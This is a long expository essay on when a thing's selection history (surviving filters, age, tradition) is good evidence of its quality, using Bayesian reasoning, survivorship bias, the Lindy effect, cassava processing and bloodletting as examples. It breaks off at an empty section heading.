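# Selection history as evidence of quality when checking costs too much

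## What survival shows about a thing nobody has checked

People rely every day on things whose quality they have not checked and often could not check, such as a grandmother's recipe, a pension fund, a stranger selling a used camera online, the software in an aircraft, or an answer from an AI system. They usually go by history instead. The recipe has fed several generations, the fund has outlasted its rivals, and the software has passed its tests. Statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers of science have each studied, in some form, when such a history is good evidence of quality. The answer depends mostly on what did the selecting and how many candidates failed.

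An artifact here is anything made or handed down that a user relies on, such as a technique, a remedy, a fund, a program or an AI output. A filter is any process that removes some artifacts and keeps others, such as daily use, competition, hostile attack, expert review or automatic tests. An artifact's selection history is the record of the filters it has passed, including how many candidates entered them and how many they removed. Users usually have only the surviving artifact and a rough idea of its age.

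A filter can act only on what it detects. A restaurant closes when diners stop coming, so this filter selects for restaurants that attract diners. The number of diners is a proxy for good cooking, meaning a measurable thing the filter selects on in place of the quality the user wants. Diners notice a burnt sauce at once, but they will not trace an illness ten years later to the fat the kitchen fried in. Slow harm of this sort is a blind spot, which is a kind of defect the filter does not remove because the defect causes no failure the filter can detect.

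Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives petrol as an ordinary good with well-known characteristics, clothes as a search good that buyers inspect before paying, and wine as an experience good whose quality buyers learn by drinking it. Phillip Nelson drew up this scheme in 1970, and *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the user cannot judge even after use. The owner of a repaired car can tell that it runs, but not whether it needed the new part. The customer's worry, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer put it in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), "does not disappear even after repair and payment of the bill". Customers cannot leave over a fault they never learn of, so a garage can keep them for thirty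 years while replacing sound parts, and its survival is very weak evidence of its honesty.

### Accept, check or reject

A user can accept an artifact unchecked, pay for a check, or do without it. Suppose a check catches every defect. Let p be the probability that the artifact has a defect, L the loss if the user relies on a defective one, and C the cost of the check. The average loss from accepting the artifact unchecked is pL, so the user should accept it unchecked when pL is less than C.

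If an artifact has a 2% chance of a defect and a check costs 300, the check is worth its price only when a defect would cost more than 15,000. A defect costing 10,000 gives an expected loss of 200, which is less than the price of the check. A defect costing 100,000 gives an expected loss of 2,000, nearly seven times that price. The cost of a defect depends on how the artifact is used, so the same program can be worth accepting unchecked in a hobbyist's weather station and worth checking fully in a hospital.

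Rejection can be the best choice when even a sound artifact would bring little benefit. Suppose a sound one would bring a benefit of 250 and a defective one a loss of 100,000. Checking then costs 300 to secure at most 250, and accepting the artifact unchecked carries an expected loss of 2,000, so the user does best to reject it.

A real check catches only a share d of the defects, so it saves dpL, which the user should compare with C. For a credence quality, d may be close to zero at any price the user could pay. The check is then not worth buying even if the loss would be large, and the user must either trust the thing or refuse it.

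Under the rule, the largest probability of a defect that a user should tolerate without checking is also C divided by L. In the example, that is 3% when the loss is 10,000 and 0.3% when it is 100,000. To apply the rule, the user must estimate p, and selection history is often the only evidence available.

### How much a survival counts for

Survival is evidence of quality to the extent that good artifacts survive more often than bad ones. The likelihood ratio measures this: it is the probability that a good artifact survives, divided by the probability that a bad one does. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when one writes the probabilities as odds:

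odds of good after survival = odds of good before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 10% of candidates are good, that good ones survive a filter with probability 0.9, and that bad ones survive it with probability 0.3. The odds that a candidate is good are 1 to 9 before filtering. Survival multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of 3, which gives 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 candidates, 90 of the 100 good ones survive and 270 of the 900 bad ones survive, so 90 of the 360 survivors are good. Three in four survivors are bad, even though the filter removes most of the bad candidates and keeps nearly all the good ones.

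People find this hard to believe because they think about the filter and forget what went into it. Lipton (2005), in *The truth about science*, retells a demonstration with a medical test that never misses the disease but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. One person in 1,000 is ill. Most of the Harvard Medical School staff and students who were asked put the chance that a patient with a positive result is ill at 95%. The right answer is just under 2%, because a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 20 but the odds of illness before the test are only 1 to 999.

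Passing several independent filters can be strong evidence of quality even when passing any one of them is weak evidence. Filters are independent here if, among bad artifacts and among good ones, passing one filter does not change the chance of passing the next. Their likelihood ratios then multiply. Three independent filters of the strength above give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 1, or 75%.

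Suppose instead that 180 of the 900 bad candidates have a defect that none of the filters can detect, and that each filter passes one in eight of the other 720. The first filter still passes 180 + 90 = 270 bad candidates. Later filters can remove only the 90, so at least 180 bad candidates always remain.

| Filters passed | Good survivors | Bad survivors, independent filters | Share good | Bad survivors, shared blind spot | Share good |
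|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% | 900 | 10% |
| One | 90 | 270 | 25% | 270 | 25% |
| Two | 81 | 81 | 50% | 191 | 30% |
| Three | 73 | 24 | 75% | 181 | 29% |

When the filters share a blind spot, the third makes matters slightly worse because it still wrongly removes good artifacts. The extreme case is applying the same filter twice. Redhead (2001) makes the point in Bayesian terms in *Quests of a Realist*, a review of a book on scientific realism. Once someone has used evidence to rule out every hypothesis that conflicts with it, the same evidence lends no further support to the hypotheses that remain.

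Laboratory scientists deliberately look for independent evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* cites Ian Hacking's example of small dense bodies in blood platelets, which show up under both a light microscope and a transmission electron microscope. The two instruments use different physical processes, so a fault that produced false dense bodies in one would be unlikely to produce them in the other. If the second instrument had been another light microscope of the same make, the agreement would have been much weaker evidence that the bodies were real.

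These figures can be used in the decision rule. If "bad" means "has a defect" and 10% of the candidates are good at the start, a user needs six independent filters of this strength to bring the chance of a defect below 3%, the limit for a loss of 10,000. For a loss of 100,000 the user needs eight. That is only two more filters for ten times the loss, but truly independent filters are not easy to find, and no number of filters with the shared blind spot is enough.

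### The candidates that are missing

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a group by its survivors while ignoring the members that a filter removed. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald had to estimate which parts of an aircraft were most vulnerable, using data from aircraft that had returned. Holes in a returning plane show where a plane can be hit and still fly. The case for armour is strongest where the returning planes have few holes, because the planes hit there did not return.

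For artifacts, the number of candidates filtered out matters first because it shows how severe the filter was. If 10% of entrants are good and 36% survive, at most 28% of the survivors (10/36) can be good, and only if the filter removes no good ones. If 95% survive, at most 10.5% of the survivors can be good, so passing is almost no evidence of quality. A user who knows only that an artifact "passed review" cannot distinguish these cases.

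How many entrants could have passed by luck also depends on how many there were. *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument*, a paper in the philosophy of science, describes a customer who asks a firm called Psychics-R-Us for a genuine psychic. The firm has him type in a random three-digit number, and a woman named Clara names it without having seen it. He is impressed, because a guesser would be right once in a thousand tries. Then he learns that the firm put the question to 100,000 candidates and rejected everyone who got it wrong. About 100 people would have named the number by luck. If the pool held a single real psychic, the chance that Clara is that person is about 1 in 100.

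The likelihood ratio for Clara is still 1,000, and the customer was right to think her answer unusual, but he got the starting odds wrong. He treated Clara as a person somebody had recommended, when she was one of 100,000 applicants. Something similar happened in early telepathy research. Joseph Banks Rhine, a parapsychologist, believed he had found a few people with extrasensory perception among several hundred, and he calculated how improbable their card guesses were. His critics objected that his calculation left out all the subjects he had dropped earlier for poor scores.

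However, selection can sometimes improve evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) analyses a researcher who draws k observations, each equal to the true effect plus random noise, and shows an evaluator only the highest. An evaluator who knows k can adjust the threshold for acceptance to account for this selection. If the noise is normally distributed, this evaluator makes fewer wrong rejections, for the same rate of wrong acceptances, than one who sees a single random observation. The evaluator decides worse if the noise is exponential, which has a thicker upper tail. Gumbel noise lies on the boundary between these cases, and k then makes no difference as long as the evaluator knows it.

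Evaluators looking at a survivor are usually uncertain about k, and this uncertainty tends to harm them. They will also overrate the best score among many candidates if they take it at face value, as the records of investment funds show.

### Age, and what it predicts

Often a user knows only the length of a selection history. According to a popular rule of thumb called the Lindy effect, the longer a non-perishable thing has lasted, the longer it will go on lasting. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who popularized the term in *Antifragile* (2012), gave the example of a book that has been in print for forty years and can be expected to stay in print for another forty.

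The rule holds exactly for one family of lifetimes, the Pareto distributions. In these, the chance of an artifact lasting beyond age t is (m/t)^α, where m is a minimum age and α is a positive exponent. An artifact that has already reached age t then reaches a later age u with probability (t/u)^α. Adding up these probabilities over all later ages gives the expected remaining life, which is t/(α − 1) when α is above 1. A forty-year-old book's expected remaining life is therefore forty years if α is 2 and twenty years if α is 3. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite and the formula fails.

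The formula implies that an artifact of age t has a yearly risk of removal of about α/t, so the risk falls with age. With α = 2, it is 20% a year at age ten and 2% a year at age one hundred. The rule excludes perishable things because their risk can rise with age, as it does for humans from middle age on. The average risk can fall even if no single artifact becomes sturdier, because a population that mixes fragile and sturdy artifacts loses the fragile ones early.

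The Lindy effect predicts only how long an artifact will last, since "sturdy" here means "hard to remove". Whether age is also evidence of quality depends on why artifacts of that type disappear. If bad ones fail visibly and users drop them, an old one has passed many tests. But artifacts also last because switching takes a lot of money or effort, because a law requires them, or because nobody can tell that they don't work. Newspaper horoscopes, for example, draw on a practice about two thousand years old, which is good reason to expect horoscopes in the next century but no reason to consult them. In Bayes' rule, if worthless artifacts last as long as good ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and age doesn't change the odds that an artifact is good.

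The exponent α is also easy to misestimate in practice, because estimating it requires the lifetimes of artifacts that vanished, and a list of famous old books or tools contains none of them. Engineers of safety-critical software have gone furthest with the separate calculation of how much a long run without failure shows about the risk of failure.

### Van Fraassen, Lipton and the next test

Philosophers of science have argued for more than forty years over the same inference, applied to theories instead of artifacts. Scientific realists hold that our best theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can see, such as electrons. Their main argument, which Hilary Putnam made famous in the 1970s, is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Lipton illustrates it with a map of a rainforest. A traveller cannot check the whole map, but every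 spot she checks matches it. It would be very odd if the map were wrong everywhere else, so she concludes that it is generally accurate.

Bas van Fraassen replied in 1980 that the success of current theories can be explained without a miracle and without assuming that the theories are true. He compared theories to animals such as mice, which run from cats because species that did not cope with their enemies no longer exist. Theories also face fierce competition, and "only the successful theories survive" (quoted in Park, *On the Evolutionary Defense of Scientific Antirealism*). On his account, the surviving theories will be successful whether or not they are true.

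Lipton grants that this explains something, but he argues that selection can explain why all the members of a group have a trait without explaining why any one of them does. If a club admits only people with red hair, the admission rule explains why everyone in the room has red hair, but not why Tim, one of the members, has it. Jarrett Leplin made the same objection using tennis. Strict qualifying rounds explain why the Wimbledon finalists are great players, but each finalist got through those rounds by being great. Park complains that explaining a theory's success by its survival reverses the order, since the theory first predicted well and survived as a result. Lyons (2003), in *Explaining the Success of a Scientific Theory*, points out that van Fraassen had noted this gap himself in a footnote.

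Removing failures explains why the survivors have clean records, whatever produced those records, but it doesn't by itself give a reason to expect a survivor to pass the next test. To expect that, we need to think the survivor has some property that caused the earlier passes and will still be there next time. If Clara guessed the first number by luck, for example, her chance of guessing a second is one in a thousand, the same as it was for the first.

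*The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* defends van Fraassen's side by arguing that once the selection procedure explains why scientists hold successful theories, the success of each one needs no further explanation and may as well be a coincidence. Similarly, the customer of Psychics-R-Us is entitled to his refund even though he cannot explain how the psychic Clara succeeded. But the paper also lists ways in which theories differ from Clara. They have succeeded repeatedly, they have predicted things that nobody knew at the time, and people expect them to keep succeeding.

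K. Brad Wray, who has defended van Fraassen in several papers, argues that a species that has survived until now normally goes on surviving unless its environment changes or new competitors arrive. Those exceptions matter, since about 99% of all the species that ever lived are extinct. For an artifact, a change of environment means a change in the range and frequency of the situations in which people use it, and users put old artifacts to new uses all the time.

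Lipton does not think the realists win. He judges the base-rate objection harder to answer than van Fraassen's. Only a small fraction of possible false theories would pass the tests that our best theories have passed, but there are so many possible false theories that they may still make up most of the theories able to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has an independent way to find out the base rate of true theories. History gives the doubters some support. Lyons lists theories that made successful new predictions and that scientists now regard as false, among them the caloric theory of heat, Dalton's atomic theory and Bohr's 1913 model of the atom.

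The theories on Lyons's list were false, yet they passed further tests. Someone who wanted only correct predictions would have done well, for a time, to rely on them. Most users of artifacts are in that position, because they want the bridge to stand or the program to run and don't need a true account of why it does.

In the worked example, a fresh candidate has a 36% chance of passing the filter. A candidate that has passed once has a 45% chance of passing a second, independent filter of the same strength, and after three passes the chance of a fourth is 75%. So a record of survival can be a reason to expect further survival, which favours relying on survivors. But the rise comes entirely from the assumption that good and bad artifacts differ in some lasting way that affects whether they pass. If artifacts passed or failed by luck alone, the chance would stay at 36% however long the record.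 Lipton's objection is therefore sound as a demand for grounds to believe in that lasting difference, and van Fraassen's point holds as a warning that the existence of successful survivors does not supply those grounds.

What survival shows also depends on the basis for selection. *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science* objects to Wray's version of the selection story, in which scientists' interests and preferences drive the choice of theories. The paper argues that if this were the whole mechanism, science should resemble art, where the standards of selection look faddish and can change radically over time. Survival is evidence about the world, rather than about the selectors' taste, when selection depends on experiments that can go wrong whatever anyone prefers.

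A user can sometimes establish the lasting difference without understanding it. Lipton, writing alongside Redhead in the 2001 symposium, gives the example of a barometer. Someone who doesn't know how it works can record how often a storm follows a fall in the reading. The match between forecasts and weather is new evidence that justifies trusting the instrument. The user only needs to be able to see the weather. With a credence quality, the user has no outcome to compare with the forecast, and longer use does not provide one.

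## Cassava processing: a tradition that works without being understood

Cassava, or manioc, is a starchy root that people eat throughout the tropics. According to The Conversation's *Cassava*, farmers domesticated it about 10,000 years ago on the southern edge of the Amazon basin and bred it into a crop that grows well in poor soil and resists nearly all pests. It is also very poisonous, because damaged roots release cyanide. The Tukanoans, an indigenous people of the Colombian Amazon, nevertheless grow mainly bitter varieties, which contain the most cyanide. Wilson and Dufour (2002) point out in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?* that the Tukanoans could grow less poisonous kinds, and suppose they prefer the bitter ones partly for their higher yields.

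They can live on bitter cassava because they process it for days. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) quotes a description by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) made the procedure famous. Women scrape the roots, grate them and wash the pulp to separate it into fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, but must leave the fibre and starch to stand for two more days before baking them into bread. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

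The chemistry is simple once someone has explained it. An intact root stores its cyanide in sugar compounds, apart from an enzyme that can break them down. Grating or pounding tears the cells open and mixes the two, and the hydrogen cyanide that forms then escapes into the air or dissolves in water, as the FAO, the United Nations' food agency, explains. The anthropologist Darna Dufour measured the cyanide at each stage of the Tukanoan procedure. It fell every time until the amount was negligible, according to Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*

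*Total cyanide quantification in processing stages of cassava flour* gives cyanide figures for a different product, a Brazilian flour made by grinding, pressing and roasting the root.

| Stage | Total cyanide (mg per kg) | Share of the starting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh root | 160 | 100% |
| After grinding | 149 | 93% |
| After pressing | 68 | 43% |
| After roasting | 5 | 3% |

Cassava processing is the standard example of causal opacity, which means that a technique's users cannot tell which steps matter or why. Grinding starts the enzymatic reaction that frees the cyanide for later steps to remove, but grinding itself removes only 7% of it. Even someone who measured the cyanide in a laboratory after each step would think grinding nearly useless if they did not know about the enzyme.

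### Henrich's argument for faith in tradition

Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who decides to think for herself. She concludes that the procedure is meant to remove the bitter taste, and finds that the bitterness still goes when she leaves out some of the slower steps. Nobody vomits or has stomach pains, and she has more time for her children. Years or decades later, her family develops chronic cyanide poisoning, which can cause goitre (a swollen neck) and nerve damage. By then nobody would connect the illness with the change in cooking.

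A girl learning the technique also has little chance to learn from cases of cyanide poisoning, because the technique works and she has rarely or never seen one. Henrich concludes that individual learning is not worthwhile in such situations. In his view, natural selection favoured people who often trusted inherited traditions over their own intuition and experience.

He supports this with what happened when cassava reached West Africa without the methods for processing it. The Portuguese took the crop there at the beginning of the seventeenth century, and it spread widely because it yields well in dry or infertile ground. Hundreds of years later, chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious health problem in Africa. Some groups have developed effective processing methods, but these are spreading slowly, and some local methods even raise the cyanide content.

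In a later article, *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, Henrich (2023) makes the same case with maize. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to cornmeal. The alkali in the ash releases the vitamin niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease caused by niacin deficiency. Cooks told interviewers that adding ash was just their custom and that the recipe did not need it. Europeans and Americans who ate maize without any such treatment did badly. Slate Star Codex puts the American toll at three million cases of vitamin deficiency and up to 100,000 deaths.

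The review's conclusion that "for basically all of history, using reason would get you killed" is stronger than Henrich's. His examples show only that a person who reasons from what she can see will go wrong when she can't see the harm.

### Hayek's rules and Chesterton's fence

Two earlier writers defended inherited practices on related grounds. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that people follow many rules whose purpose they cannot state. He thought these rules spread because the groups that kept them did better than other groups, whether or not anyone had ever understood the rules. He preferred such rules to be voluntary, so that a few people could break one at their own risk and everyone else could compare the results.

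Cassava fits the first part of this account better than the second. For many years, a neighbour who compared the sceptical mother with other women would see that her family was just as healthy and that she had more free time. Voluntary rule-breaking helps a group find better rules only if the harm from a bad change appears early enough for others to notice. Selection between groups can act on slower harms, but a group has hundreds of customs, and a prosperous group can keep a harmful one because its other customs are good.

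In *The Thing* (1929), the English essayist G. K. Chesterton described a man who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to remove it. A wiser man refuses to let him until he can say what the fence is for. Chesterton thought that somebody had put the fence up for a reason, and that a reformer who did not know the reason could not judge whether it still applied.

The sceptical mother could satisfy Chesterton's rule, because she can correctly say that the processing removes the bitterness. But she has missed its more important purpose, which perhaps nobody in her society has ever known. The rule therefore gives less protection to a practice with one obvious use and one hidden use than to a practice whose use is entirely unknown.

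### What the cooks could notice

Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin, two cognitive scientists, doubt that Tukanoan women need any faith to follow the tradition. They observe that the early steps, which remove most of the cyanide, obviously stop the cassava from tasting bitter and making people violently ill. Only the last stage, in which the pulp stands for two days, seems to have no visible benefit, so they wrote to Dufour to ask whether it changes the taste.

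Dufour answered that it does. The delay improves the fermentation, which makes the bread taste more like sourdough and gives it a more bread-like texture. The Tukanoans like both, and often remark on how well a particular woman makes bread. Dufour added that the last steps are "costly in time, but not effort". The hard work goes into the steps with an obvious benefit, and the step with the hidden benefit is mostly waiting.

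Mercier and Morin admit that this does not quite settle the matter. Dufour spoke of a strong cultural preference, and people tend to like the food they grew up with, so the Tukanoans may have kept the waiting period out of conformity and learned to like the result. Mercier and Morin suggest giving both kinds of bread to people from various cultures to see which they prefer. In his 2023 article, Henrich restates his view that humans evolved to put faith in inherited culture, but he does not answer the objection about taste. A similar objection may also apply to the maize example, since cooking maize in alkali also loosens the hulls and helps the meal hold together as dough.

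If taste does explain the waiting period, people remove the cyanide as a side effect of making the bread as sour as they like it. Taste is then a proxy for safety only as long as good flavour and low cyanide go together. The women would have good reason to expect the recipe to make good-tasting bread. Its age would be much weaker evidence that the bread won't slowly poison them, because a recipe that gave the same flavour and left more cyanide could have lasted just as long.

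In *Reason isn't magic*, Hoffman criticizes the comparison with Africa. He asks how many days of work people saved by processing cassava less, and how many people escaped starvation because they had a crop that grew where others failed. Without those figures, we can say only that Africans made a trade, not that they were worse off overall. He also thinks it is unfair to compare a day of untrained thinking with centuries of trial and error, since someone serious about improving her life through reasoning would not stop once the food tasted acceptable. And writers chose the example, rather than picking it at random, because it is a case where people would have trouble noticing a mistake in their reasoning.

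That last point is survivorship bias in the choice of examples. Books about the wisdom of tradition describe customs that turned out to be useful and seldom include equally old ones that proved useless or harmful, as many traditional treatments did.

Hoffman's essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong as Benquo's *Reason isn't magic* (2019), where a commenter called DirectedEvolution questioned whether the process was blind. American health officials described an outbreak of cassava poisoning in which people fell ill four to six hours after the meal. Farmers could learn from such episodes which roots were dangerous, and could watch what the roots did to insects and animals. DirectedEvolution thinks that indigenous people improved the technique by careful observation and deliberate experiment, and that later generations may have handed down the steps but lost the reasons. That is plausible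 for the early steps, but quick symptoms would not have revealed the danger of the residue that harms people over years, and Henrich's argument depends on that slower harm.

The same commenter, who had read the Slate Star Codex review but not the book, quotes a researcher's finding that the Tukanoans have none of the disorders associated with cassava diets in Africa. This is much better evidence of safety than the age of the recipe, because somebody looked for the disorders. It does not prove that the processing alone keeps the Tukanoans safe. DirectedEvolution suggests that Amazonian peoples may have evolved a better tolerance for cyanide, but gives no evidence. Diet also matters, because a shortage of protein makes cyanide more dangerous. If either factor helps protect the Tukanoans, another population could copy every step of their procedure and be less safe.

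### Faster wheels and Hadza bows

Henrich's account requires that a technique can improve over generations while its users learn nothing about why it works, an idea anthropologists call the cultural niche hypothesis. *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (ASU News, 2021) describes the rival cognitive niche hypothesis, which holds that people typically refine an innovation within a lifetime and need causal understanding to do so.

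A 2019 experiment in Lille, France, tested the two ideas with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a movable weight. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass lay at the start. Students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

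The first students in the chains reached a mean speed of 123.6 metres per hour on their last attempt. The fifth, who inherited better wheels from the students before them, reached 145.7. The maximum was about 154, so this was roughly 70% of the possible improvement. Understanding did not improve, as the mean score on the ten questions was 4.60 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth. The students were not working at random, since they did somewhat better than guessers and had useful intuitions about where to put the weights.

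In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next student. The speeds rose at about the same rate, so the theories brought no clear benefit. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. The 15 who inherited a theory about the distance of the weights from the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, while the 17 who inherited one about the centre of mass mostly built lopsided wheels.

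Each of these two groups understood its own factor better than students without a theory did, and the other factor worse, probably because they stopped trying arrangements that would have shown them the other factor. Students without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their understanding. With only two factors, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. A bow or a cassava recipe has many more factors, so a partial theory could do more damage there. The sceptical mother has such a partial theory when she concludes that the procedure is about bitterness.

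In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the task in Gothenburg with 90 participants in 18 chains. One set of chains followed the Lille rules. In another, the experimenter asked participants to explain their reasoning as they worked. In a third, participants passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. The general trends matched those in Lille, and the fourth participant came close to the maximum speed under all conditions.

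Högberg and colleagues dispute the Lille team's conclusion, arguing that the task measures what people do and cannot reveal what kind of thinking produced it. A group in Lyon had already run a similar version and attributed the result to people's ability to reason about physical objects. Högberg and colleagues think that social learning and causal reasoning cannot be separated in this way. Their criticism limits what the wheel experiment can show about human evolution, but it does not affect the narrower result that a faster wheel is no sign that its latest maker understands wheels better.

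*The Role of Causal Knowledge in the Evolution of Traditional Technology* (Harris, Boyd and Wood, 2021) is a field study of bow-makers among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in north-central Tanzania. Even in the groups that forage least, men make and use bows every day. A bow involves many mechanical trade-offs, and the makers understood some but not others. Some of their important design choices seemed to follow cultural norms instead. The study did not find that certain makers knew significantly more than the rest. In his commentary *Cultural evolution* (2021), Henrich took the results to suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding, which is a weaker claim than that it evolves without any.

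A cook cannot check cassava for the last traces of cyanide, so its long-term safety is a credence quality to her. By contrast, a bow-maker who does not know why his bow shoots well can still see where the arrow lands, like the barometer user in Lipton's example, and the students in Lille saw the speed after every attempt.

### Selection among advice that nobody could judge

In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, the philosopher Ellen Clarke and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2017) ask what could drive improvement in such a case. They note that Henrich does not want to assume that people recognise good designs, which leaves open why people would copy good designs more often than bad ones. A practice could also spread because it is pleasant or easy to pass on. One possible answer they sketch is that people tend to copy the old and the respected, and that such people tend to use better tools.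 Good designs would then spread without anyone having judged them. For cassava, this would mean copying the recipes of women who had reached old age in good health.

*Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025) describes an experiment in which advice was selected even though the participants could not judge it. The experimenters divided 1,093 people into 12 small societies of six generations each. In an online fishing game, each person made 12 choices between two baits. Each bait caught one kind of fish 90% of the time and another kind 10% of the time. Some fish were worth more than others, but the participants had no reliable information about which. After playing, they edited the advice they had received so that it could be passed to the next generation. The probability that the experimenters passed a message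 on depended on how often its writer had chosen the right bait.

In half of the societies, each bait caught the same fish in every generation. In the last generation of these societies, 95.5% of the messages named a bait and only 23.6% named a fish, so people passed on what to do, mostly without saying what it was for. The odds of choosing the right bait still rose by about 8% per generation. Selection can therefore improve behaviour even if people never see the benefit. However, the experimenters did the selecting, with perfect knowledge of the outcome. They had also given the first generation correct advice, so selection only had to preserve and spread it.

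In the other societies, the fish that each bait caught switched between generations, and 78.7% of the final messages named a fish. Most messages still mentioned bait, but 68% of those explained which bait caught which fish instead of just recommending a bait. These explanations were often out of date by the time anyone read them, and the choice of bait did not reliably improve. In a changing world, explanations are more useful than bare instructions only if the cause they describe still holds or the reader can check it again.

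Roberts-Gaal and colleagues did not test what happens when a long-stable society suddenly faces a change. A bare instruction to use a particular bait would probably fail at once, and nothing in it would warn the reader. Cassava eaters in Mozambique faced a different kind of change in 1981. Their recipe still worked, but their circumstances no longer allowed them to follow it.

### Mozambique, 1981

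Hans Rosling was a district doctor in Mozambique when people there began to lose the use of their legs. A reader's comment below Mercier and Morin's essay quotes his account from *Factfulness*. Everybody knew that the local cassava needed three days of processing. But that year the harvest was terrible nationwide, and the government was buying processed cassava at the highest price ever. Poor farmers sold all they had processed and came home so hungry that they ate roots straight from the field. On 21 August 1981 Rosling worked out that the cassava had poisoned them. The disease, konzo, paralyses the legs permanently.

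Hunger and a high price had changed the conditions in which people ate cassava. None of these farmers had decided, like Henrich's sceptical mother, that the processing was unnecessary. The good record of local cassava came from years when families could wait three days, and it did not extend to raw roots in a famine.

Mercier answered the comment by saying that the victims seemed to have acute symptoms, and that people can easily learn not to eat raw cassava. Rosling's account supports him in part, since the farmers did know the rule. But Rosling also reports that nobody had ever heard of anyone being poisoned. The processing had worked so well that the community had no memory of the harm it prevented. A farmer deciding whether to eat a raw root that evening knew that he would be breaking a rule, but he had little idea how much harm the root could do. The tradition had not preserved that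 information, and he needed it to weigh the risk against his hunger.

### Bitterness, sickness and slow poisoning

Daily cooking and eating are a strict test for harms that people notice at once. Suppose properly washed cassava tastes free of bitterness 95% of the time and badly washed cassava only 5% of the time. A single taste without bitterness then has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of good washing. Households can also watch for acute sickness within hours, and they can repeat both checks with every batch. They would abandon within a month any recipe that often left cassava bitter or made people sick.

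Slow poisoning gives a much weaker signal. Suppose that 5% of people who eat fully processed cassava have goitre or trouble walking by the age of fifty, from other causes, and that 15% of those who eat the shortened version do. Seeing one healthy fifty-year-old then favours the full procedure by a likelihood ratio of 0.95 to 0.85, or about 1.12. Matching the evidence from one taste would take 27 healthy people and no sick ones. All 27 would need to have eaten the same kind of bread for most of their lives, and somebody would have to remember which kind.

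Tasting cannot make up for this, because cassava processed either way doesn't taste bitter, so taste gives no evidence of which version was used (the likelihood ratio is 1). Any selection against the shortened version must come from less direct effects, such as sick parents raising fewer children or people preferring to copy healthy elders. Such selection might work over centuries, but after about four hundred years good methods are still spreading only slowly in Africa.

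Slow harms can also escape this filter for a long time. Henrich grants that cultural evolution produces harmful practices, and gives the example of eating dead relatives, which spread prion diseases. These diseases destroy the brain. One of them, kuru, spread through such funeral meals in Papua New Guinea, and its first symptoms could appear decades after the meal.

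## Bloodletting and folk remedies: treatments that lasted without working

Bloodletting means drawing blood from a patient with a blade or leeches to treat an illness. In ancient Greece, Hippocrates recommended it for most diseases. *Once upon a time, inflammation* lists Galen, the Persian physician Avicenna and the doctors of the French kings among its later supporters. One of them, Ambroise Paré, bled a young man 27 times in four days. In 1799, George Washington's physicians took an estimated five to seven pints of blood from him in sixteen hours for a fever and throat infection, according to Hektoen International, and he died the next night.

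Doctors still use bloodletting for a few conditions, such as iron overload, but it was useless or harmful for fevers and infections. Hospital doctors saw many pneumonia patients, who usually recovered or died within weeks, unlike people with slow cassava poisoning. Yet bloodletting remained in use for more than two thousand years.

### Pierre Louis counts the deaths

In the early nineteenth century, the Paris doctor François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs and that leeches placed on the skin near the organ would treat them. France imported 42 million leeches in 1833, as Alfredo Morabia recounts in the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*. Another Paris doctor, Pierre Louis, doubted the theory. From his case records, he chose 77 patients who had been healthy until they caught the same well-defined form of pneumonia, and divided them by the day of their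 first bleeding.

| First bleeding | Patients | Deaths | Share who died | Average illness of those who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 4 | 41 | 18 | 44% | About 17 days |
| Days 5 to 9 | 36 | 9 | 25% | 20 days |

Louis called the difference in deaths "startling and apparently absurd". The last column, which makes early bleeding look helpful, leaves out the patients who died. If early bleeding killed frail patients who would otherwise have recovered slowly, the survivors' average illness would be shorter even if bleeding had cured nobody faster.

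The deaths do not prove that early bleeding killed people, either. The early group had nearly twice as many patients over fifty, and patients had to survive to the fifth day to enter the late group. Louis found no difference in the severity of symptoms between the groups. All of his patients were bled, so he could not compare them with patients who were not. He concluded that bleeding had narrow limits, but that doctors should still use it for severe inflammation of an important organ.

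Other doctors soon published their own counts. Brabin (2021), in *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia*, added up hospital figures, mostly from the 1820s to the 1850s. Of 2,648 pneumonia patients whom doctors bled, 19.9% died, compared with 12.8% of those given only other treatments. These were not controlled comparisons, because the patients who were not bled mostly came later and the records of age are patchy. At the Edinburgh Royal Infirmary, 34% of one series of bled patients died, compared with under 3% of a later series who were not bled. At the Seraphim hospital in Stockholm, the death rates were 11.5% with bleeding and 10.2% without. Bleeding probably raised the death rate, but nobody can tell from these counts by how much.

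### What a doctor could see at the bedside

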